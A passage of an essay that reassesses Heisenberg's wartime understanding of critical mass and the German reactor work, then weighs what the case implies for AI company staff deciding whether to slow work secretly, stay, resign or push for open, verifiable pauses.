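Here R is the radius of the sphere and l is a length that depends on how far neutrons spread in the material. When R reaches πl/2, the cosine falls to zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which means the chain reaction can sustain itself without the source. McCauley (2024) observes that the formula applies to spherical bombs as well as spherical reactors, but that Heisenberg misinterpreted it.

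### What he knew during the war

Several pieces of evidence suggest a much smaller wartime figure. The long army report of early 1942 put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms. Meyer and Schwarz agree with Walker that Heisenberg must have been responsible for that estimate, whoever wrote the text. They also note that Hahn remembered a figure of 50 kilograms, and that Ardenne, in whose laboratory Houtermans worked, recalled Heisenberg telling him "a few kilograms". Heisenberg's pineapple remark at the Speer meeting also suggests a smaller figure.

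Rose and his allies dismiss the most important of these documents. Logan (1999), in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, argues that the army report's small figure is a speculative aside about plutonium, which nobody in Germany had yet made. He says the main text describes an unworkable "reactor-bomb" weighing many tons. Paul Müller, a young theorist on the project, had studied a device of this kind in 1940, a reactor with highly enriched uranium and water that was meant to run out of control. But Heisenberg correctly told Hahn at Farm Hall that a bomb needs fast neutrons, and his 1939 report had already ruled out any uranium explosive except almost pure uranium-235.

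If Heisenberg knew the right figure, his talk of tons at Farm Hall needs explaining. Meyer and Schwarz suggest that he was hiding his knowledge from possible eavesdroppers so that he could bargain with it later, and that he gave Hahn, a chemist, a simplified picture. Neither idea is convincing. Heisenberg had laughed at the thought of microphones, and a model that made the bomb too heavy for an aircraft to carry would be an odd way to explain how it worked. He more likely had a rough figure of tens of kilograms at some point in the war, had never derived it properly, and could not reconstruct it when Hahn pressed him. This would explain both the small wartime numbers and his confusion on 6 August.

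The army report is also a problem for Powers's argument that Heisenberg knew the small figure and told officials a large one. If the estimate in the report came from Heisenberg, he was not hiding it, because the army had it in writing. If it came from someone else, Powers can't use the report, his best document on the question, to show what Heisenberg knew.

If Heisenberg thought a bomb would take tons of a material that Germany could not separate even in small amounts, he had no secret to withhold and was being honest when he told officials that a bomb was out of reach.

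People have drawn opposite conclusions from the speed of the correction. Meyer and Schwarz find it hard to believe that Heisenberg misunderstood the critical mass throughout the war and then put it right in little more than a week, so they think he must already have understood it. But Frisch and Peierls had needed only a few days for the calculation in 1940, and Heisenberg, unlike them, knew that a bomb worked and that an aircraft could carry it. Teller thought the lecture mostly right, apart from a detail that the Los Alamos scientists had debated for weeks. He concluded that Heisenberg "could not have worked on the atomic bomb seriously". If Teller was right, Heisenberg could have done the calculation all along but had never given it a week's attention, which is better evidence of a lack of interest than of incompetence or sabotage.

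### Misunderstanding, scarcity or no project at all

Rose believed that Heisenberg would certainly have built a bomb if he had been able to, and that bad physics stopped him. Amand Lucas, in Europhysics News (2007), contrasts Heisenberg's error with that of Frisch and Peierls, who calculated a critical mass of about a pound. Their figure was far too low, but their optimism helped give the British project its high priority. In Lucas's view, Heisenberg's error pushed the German project into the background.

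This contrast gives the error too much importance. Popp and colleagues think Heisenberg was "entirely correct" that Germany could not produce a uranium bomb during the war, because enriching the uranium was too hard. Harteck's first enrichment method had failed by the autumn of 1941, and his centrifuges never got beyond experiments. Calculating the critical mass correctly would not have made enrichment any easier. Bernstein and Cassidy take a more moderate view than Rose. They think the physicists wanted the project to succeed, at least at first, and later convinced themselves that a wartime bomb was not feasible, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated the technical difficulties.

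Walker puts much less weight on the physics. He calls Heisenberg's performance at Farm Hall "temporary confusion" and argues that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'". The Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had.

Heisenberg's lecture to officials on 26 February 1942 is good evidence for Walker. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, he compared neutrons to a human population, with fission as marriage and capture as death. In natural uranium, deaths outnumber births. In pure uranium-235, hardly any neutrons are captured, so if the lump is big enough that few escape through the surface, the population grows enormously in a fraction of a second. Heisenberg admitted that this explosive was very hard to obtain, but said that element 94 from a working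 reactor would be much easier.

Heisenberg had no need to explain the easier route to the minister of education and other senior officials if he was trying to keep the bomb from Hitler. Weizsäcker had already told the army about a reactor route in 1940, but these officials were a new audience, and the project needed new money because the army was pulling out. The lecture was also well short of a proposal for a weapon, because Heisenberg didn't give a critical mass, date or cost for one. He was asking for support for reactor research, and the explosives were one of its attractions.

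Popp and colleagues reject Walker's claim that the scientists worked as hard as they could. They find no German work on the behaviour of fast neutrons in uranium-235, the central problem of a uranium bomb. The army also did not seriously support building cyclotrons for plutonium research. During the war, German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in open journals, and Heisenberg edited a book on cosmic radiation. Peierls followed the German journals from Britain and concluded that there was no crash programme.

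They conclude from this that Germany never started a bomb project, rather than starting one and failing. They raise the possibility that the physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime, but write only, "We will never know."

A fact from their own paper qualifies their case against the scientists. In May 1941 an American government committee was also still describing bombs that ran on slow neutrons, and it took up fast neutrons only in its second report, in July. German confusion before that summer was therefore fairly ordinary, but in Germany nobody corrected it. Walker and Popp also agree more than their tone suggests, since both say that the German state never launched an industrial bomb programme. They disagree about whether the reactor work should count as trying to build a bomb, and about how hard the scientists pushed it.

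### The last reactor

The B-VIII experiment at Haigerloch shows how far the reactor work had got. Heisenberg's group hung 664 uranium cubes on wires in a tank of heavy water, with graphite and ordinary water around it. They used about one and a half tons each of uranium and heavy water. In 1947 Heisenberg wrote that the material had been "just insufficient" and that relatively little extra uranium would probably have been enough.

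Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*, tested that claim. They measured the density of a surviving uranium cube, traced an old analysis of the heavy water's purity and estimated how much boron, which absorbs neutrons, the graphite contained. Then they simulated the reactor. Heisenberg's group had counted 6.7 times as many neutrons outside the core with the uranium and heavy water in place as with the core empty. The simulation gave about 6.5, so it seems sound.

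According to the simulation, each generation of neutrons in B-VIII was 94 percent as large as the one before, so the chain reaction died out without an outside source of neutrons. A reactor needs 100 percent, which would have taken about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water. Even if the Germans had pooled everything they had, they would have reached only 96 percent. German graphite contained too much boron to replace the heavy water. *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s*, a forensic study of surviving fuel, rules out any significant production of bomb material in that fuel, because the metal contains only natural traces of plutonium.

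These results contradict Weizsäcker's boast of a "workable engine". They also make it hard to believe that Heisenberg was deliberately slowing work on the reactor. His group was still building it in April 1945, and he thought afterwards that he had nearly succeeded. *Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8* (2025) traces his analysis of the experiment to his 1939 result for a sphere, although B-VIII was a cylinder.

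Park and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a working reactor during the war. Their conclusion is convincing for the uranium and heavy water that Germany had, but those amounts depended partly on earlier decisions. Popp and colleagues think Germany could have built several heavy-water plants of its own, though Allied bombers might have destroyed them. Harteck complained at Farm Hall that officials had argued over methods because nobody would spend ten million marks on heavy water if three million might do. Heisenberg said the same evening that he had done everything he could to further the heavy-water work, and added that heavy water "cannot produce an explosive". Harteck replied, "Not until the engine [the reactor] is running."

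## How the case is used in arguments about AI insiders

Hardly anyone who writes about AI holds up Heisenberg as a model for people inside AI companies. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) comes closest to using the case explicitly, but it doubts that such restraint would work. It predicts that if all AI researchers were asked to agree never to build the technology, some would refuse to join and others would join and cheat. Its historical example is the Copenhagen meeting, where it says Heisenberg and Bohr "pledged they will not create an atomic bomb". They made no such pledge, and even by Heisenberg's account, Bohr thought the idea was hopeless. The paper allows that a few individuals may have sabotaged nuclear work, but adds that plenty of others carried on.

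Writers on AI more often use the German project to ask why scientists do dangerous work, or whether a race is real. Talia Weiss read the Farm Hall transcripts while considering her own career in physics, and discussed them in *Scientific blinders* (2019). She was struck by an exchange from the night of Hiroshima, in which Gerlach asked, "What were we working for?", and Hahn answered with a list of technical aims, such as building an engine and calculating the weight of atoms. Weiss concluded that enthusiasm for German physics had blinded the group to ethical questions, which they seemed to be facing for the first time. She wants researchers in fields such as AI to ask those questions while they can still object or withdraw.

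She goes a little too far. As Bagge reminded Weizsäcker at Farm Hall, the physicists had raised the question in September 1939, and then most of them took the job. That may be the more useful warning for AI researchers, many of whom talk about the dangers of their work all the time. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a meeting with a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When asked why they worked there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

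Some people who worry about an AI race draw a different lesson from the German army's withdrawal in early 1942. Fear of a German bomb drove refugee scientists to press for an American one. Since Germany had dropped out, the argument goes, the main effect of their campaign was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. People who fear a Chinese lead in AI could likewise speed up a technology they think is dangerous in order to beat a rival that isn't trying.

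The dates weaken this argument. Roosevelt approved the American atomic programme in October 1941, when the German army was still paying for uranium research and had not yet decided against a bomb. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable then, and the mistake was to keep racing for years without finding out whether it still was. AI companies are less likely to be wrong about each other, because they release new models every few months, but the Chinese government's intentions are harder to know.

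The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) compares the wartime programmes of five powers and examines, in part, how well scientists could estimate the bomb's cost and effects for governments. Its American material makes a good comparison with the Speer meeting. Britain sent Washington the MAUD report on its latest bomb research, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. The United States later spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its project as it had in the first three.

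There is clearer evidence that Briggs held back an atomic bomb than that Heisenberg did, though Briggs did so unintentionally. It took only one determined visitor to bypass him.

### Szilard and Rotblat

Manhattan Project scientists come up far more often than German ones in arguments about AI staff, usually to explain why people build things they fear. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons Edward Teller, Leo Szilard and others kept working on it. He found these reasons "eerily similar" to those he hears from AI developers. He expects someone to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if it is technically feasible.

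Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, tried both secrecy and influence. He thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. By Ord's account, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had the idea in the next five years. Szilard's secrecy worked only until January 1939, when news of fission made the idea easier to reach. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of each other. Szilard meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep silent, but a bad cold delayed him. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and April, and the Germans held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April.

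Szilard then changed course and helped to start the American project. In July 1945 about seventy scientists signed his petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. The government listened to Szilard when he urged it to go faster, but hardly at all when he wanted it to hold back. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who joins an AI company to build up influence and use it later.

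Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project instead. An AI scientist writing in Scientific American points out that Rotblat was the only one to leave, even when the Nazi threat had ended, and is determined that AI scientists should not repeat that history. His departure did not interrupt work at Los Alamos or delay the bomb. But he remained influential after leaving, campaigning against nuclear weapons for decades and sharing the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

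*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), published by the left-wing American news site *Common Dreams*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Manhattan Project. It argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility for what they make. They do seem to have that responsibility, but Szilard's petition is a reason to doubt how much influence they have once a project is under way.

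In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons of all kinds are misdirecting AI policy. She quotes an American commission that advised Congress in 2024 to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. She finds the analogy weak in three areas: command and control, the meaning of safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She does see a similarity in command and control, since an American president alone can order a nuclear launch and a few chief executives can decide to release a powerful model. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas a model does harm later, when people use it maliciously.

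Her point also counts against using Heisenberg as a precedent. Only the German government would have ordered a German bomb, and a physicist could hope to influence the few officials involved. An AI researcher who slows down one model has no influence over what people do with the models already in use.

### The argument for inside influence

Suppose that Powers was right and Heisenberg did mean to hold the project back. An AI researcher who wanted to follow his example would still need four things to be true:

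1. The company cannot easily replace the researcher with someone keener.
2. The people in charge rely on the researcher's judgement.
3. Slowing the work changes when, or whether, the danger arrives.
4. Rivals do not fill the gap.

Heisenberg did not run the project, and if he had obstructed Diebner and the others who wanted an industrial programme in early 1942, they could probably have worked around him. He was harder to replace as an advocate. Germany had no equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and officials might have taken a clear case for a bomb seriously if Heisenberg had made one in 1940.

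Most AI staff are easier to replace than that. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. One engineer working slowly makes little difference to such a company, though a chief executive or the head of a large research team might still slow it down.

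Speer seems to have relied on Heisenberg's judgement, but the army had already turned down a bomb for its own military and industrial reasons. Advice from inside is easy to accept when it agrees with what the people in charge already want. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had the opposite experience. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes fighting Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside. He took his case to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and tried the chief executive too. Senior managers insisted that the company would not give in, but Google signed the deal.

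The German case fails the third condition most clearly. If Popp and colleagues are right about what Germany could have built, Heisenberg's advice to Speer came too late to matter.

There is now an estimate of what a much larger, open delay would achieve in AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

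The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will do much less than that. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research.

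Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's, and nobody can yet check either against events. But if the head of a leading company can gain only a few days by delaying its next big training run for six weeks, one employee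 who quietly works slowly will gain almost nothing.

If rivals fill the gap, the result depends on who they are. An anti-Nazi physicist in Berlin could be content to leave the bomb to the Americans, who had one by 1945. An AI researcher may have less reason to trust whoever is next. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against slowing at all: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Someone who secretly slowed a relatively careful company might give its lead to a careless one.

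### Staying or leaving

One good argument for staying inside an AI company doesn't depend on secretly slowing its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could reduce the risk from the whole industry. Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they have to compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

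He is vouching for the success of his own strategy, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Still, outsiders can at least check whether other companies have adopted a practice, which they could never do with a private intention to go slow.

The argument for ordinary employees to stay starts from the fact that they can be replaced. One commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a post by the activist Remmelt Ellen, argues that if a safety-minded person turns down a job, the company will hire someone who cares less. The commenter adds that enough worried people can change what an organisation believes, and even defends taking jobs that make AI more capable, because managers find it easier to dismiss a safety specialist than a worried engineer. A reply from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, agrees that such a job can be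 the best career step for some people.

People who stay can also speak in public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which an outsider could not have said with the same authority.

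The case for leaving is that an employee's work helps the company whatever the employee's intentions. Ellen argues that safety research can make products easier to sell, and that having safety researchers helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians. If managers order a researcher to do something else, the researcher can "abide, or get fired." Working long hours among highly paid colleagues also makes it harder to see the risks clearly. Weiss similarly argues that members of the Uranium Club signalled support for the regime by working within it.

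At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker quickly turned years of work for the regime into a story about principle, which is another reason to be wary of staying. People who stay need a way to find out if they are wrong. A researcher could decide in advance what the company would have to do, or refuse to do, for them to resign, and tell someone else. Without such a test, people can treat almost anything that happens as a reason to stay a little longer.

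The argument for staying is strongest for people who can name something the company does differently because of them. If a replacement would do much the same work, resigning does the cause little harm, and a public resignation may do more good than another year in the job.

### Secret and open restraint

Even successful restraint does not reassure a rival who cannot see it. If Heisenberg was holding back, the Americans, whom he most needed to convince, kept building their bomb anyway. According to Gottstein, the scientists working on it thought they were, or might be, "in a race with Heisenberg". Heisenberg's visit to Copenhagen had alarmed Bohr, and Houtermans's message that Heisenberg was delaying the work also urged the Americans to hurry.

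Secret restraint is also hard to verify afterwards. Historians still argue about Heisenberg's motives. An AI researcher who claimed years later to have held a project back would face the same doubts, and would have the same reason as Heisenberg to remember it as restraint.

Secretly slowing a project also undermines the trust it depends on. When a researcher says a model is not ready, managers listen because they think the judgement is honest. If they caught one researcher distorting results, they would have reason to doubt everyone else who raised a safety concern, including those telling the truth.

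Heisenberg had a reason for secrecy, because open refusal could have been dangerous under a dictatorship. AI staff in 2026 had other choices. On 28 July more than 1,200 of them published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers did not promise to slow their own work, and said competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

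According to Deseret News (2026), at least a quarter of the 1,376 people who had signed by August stayed anonymous. Some of them presumably thought signing could hurt their careers, even though chief executives had signed too. A named signature is therefore better evidence of conviction than an anonymous one, although the anonymous signatures also helped to show how common the worry was.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation, saying that neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani 2026, Associated Press). He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported that his announcement had been viewed more than 115 million times. He also asked researchers at other labs to reconsider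 their work. Nobody has shown that his departure slowed Anthropic down, and Rotblat's example suggests that it probably didn't. But Coxon made a visible sacrifice while his warning might still influence people, whereas Heisenberg made his claims after the war, when they could only help his reputation.

Amodei's training delay was also public, but announcing a delay does not prove that it happened. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, it said that labs would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe the proposal was sincere, and said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead", in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called temporary changes of pace a good first step, but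 told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious, which a secret pause could not do. Anthropic has started to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer. Such evaluators could tell a rival or a government whether a promised delay was real, if the companies let them report what they find.
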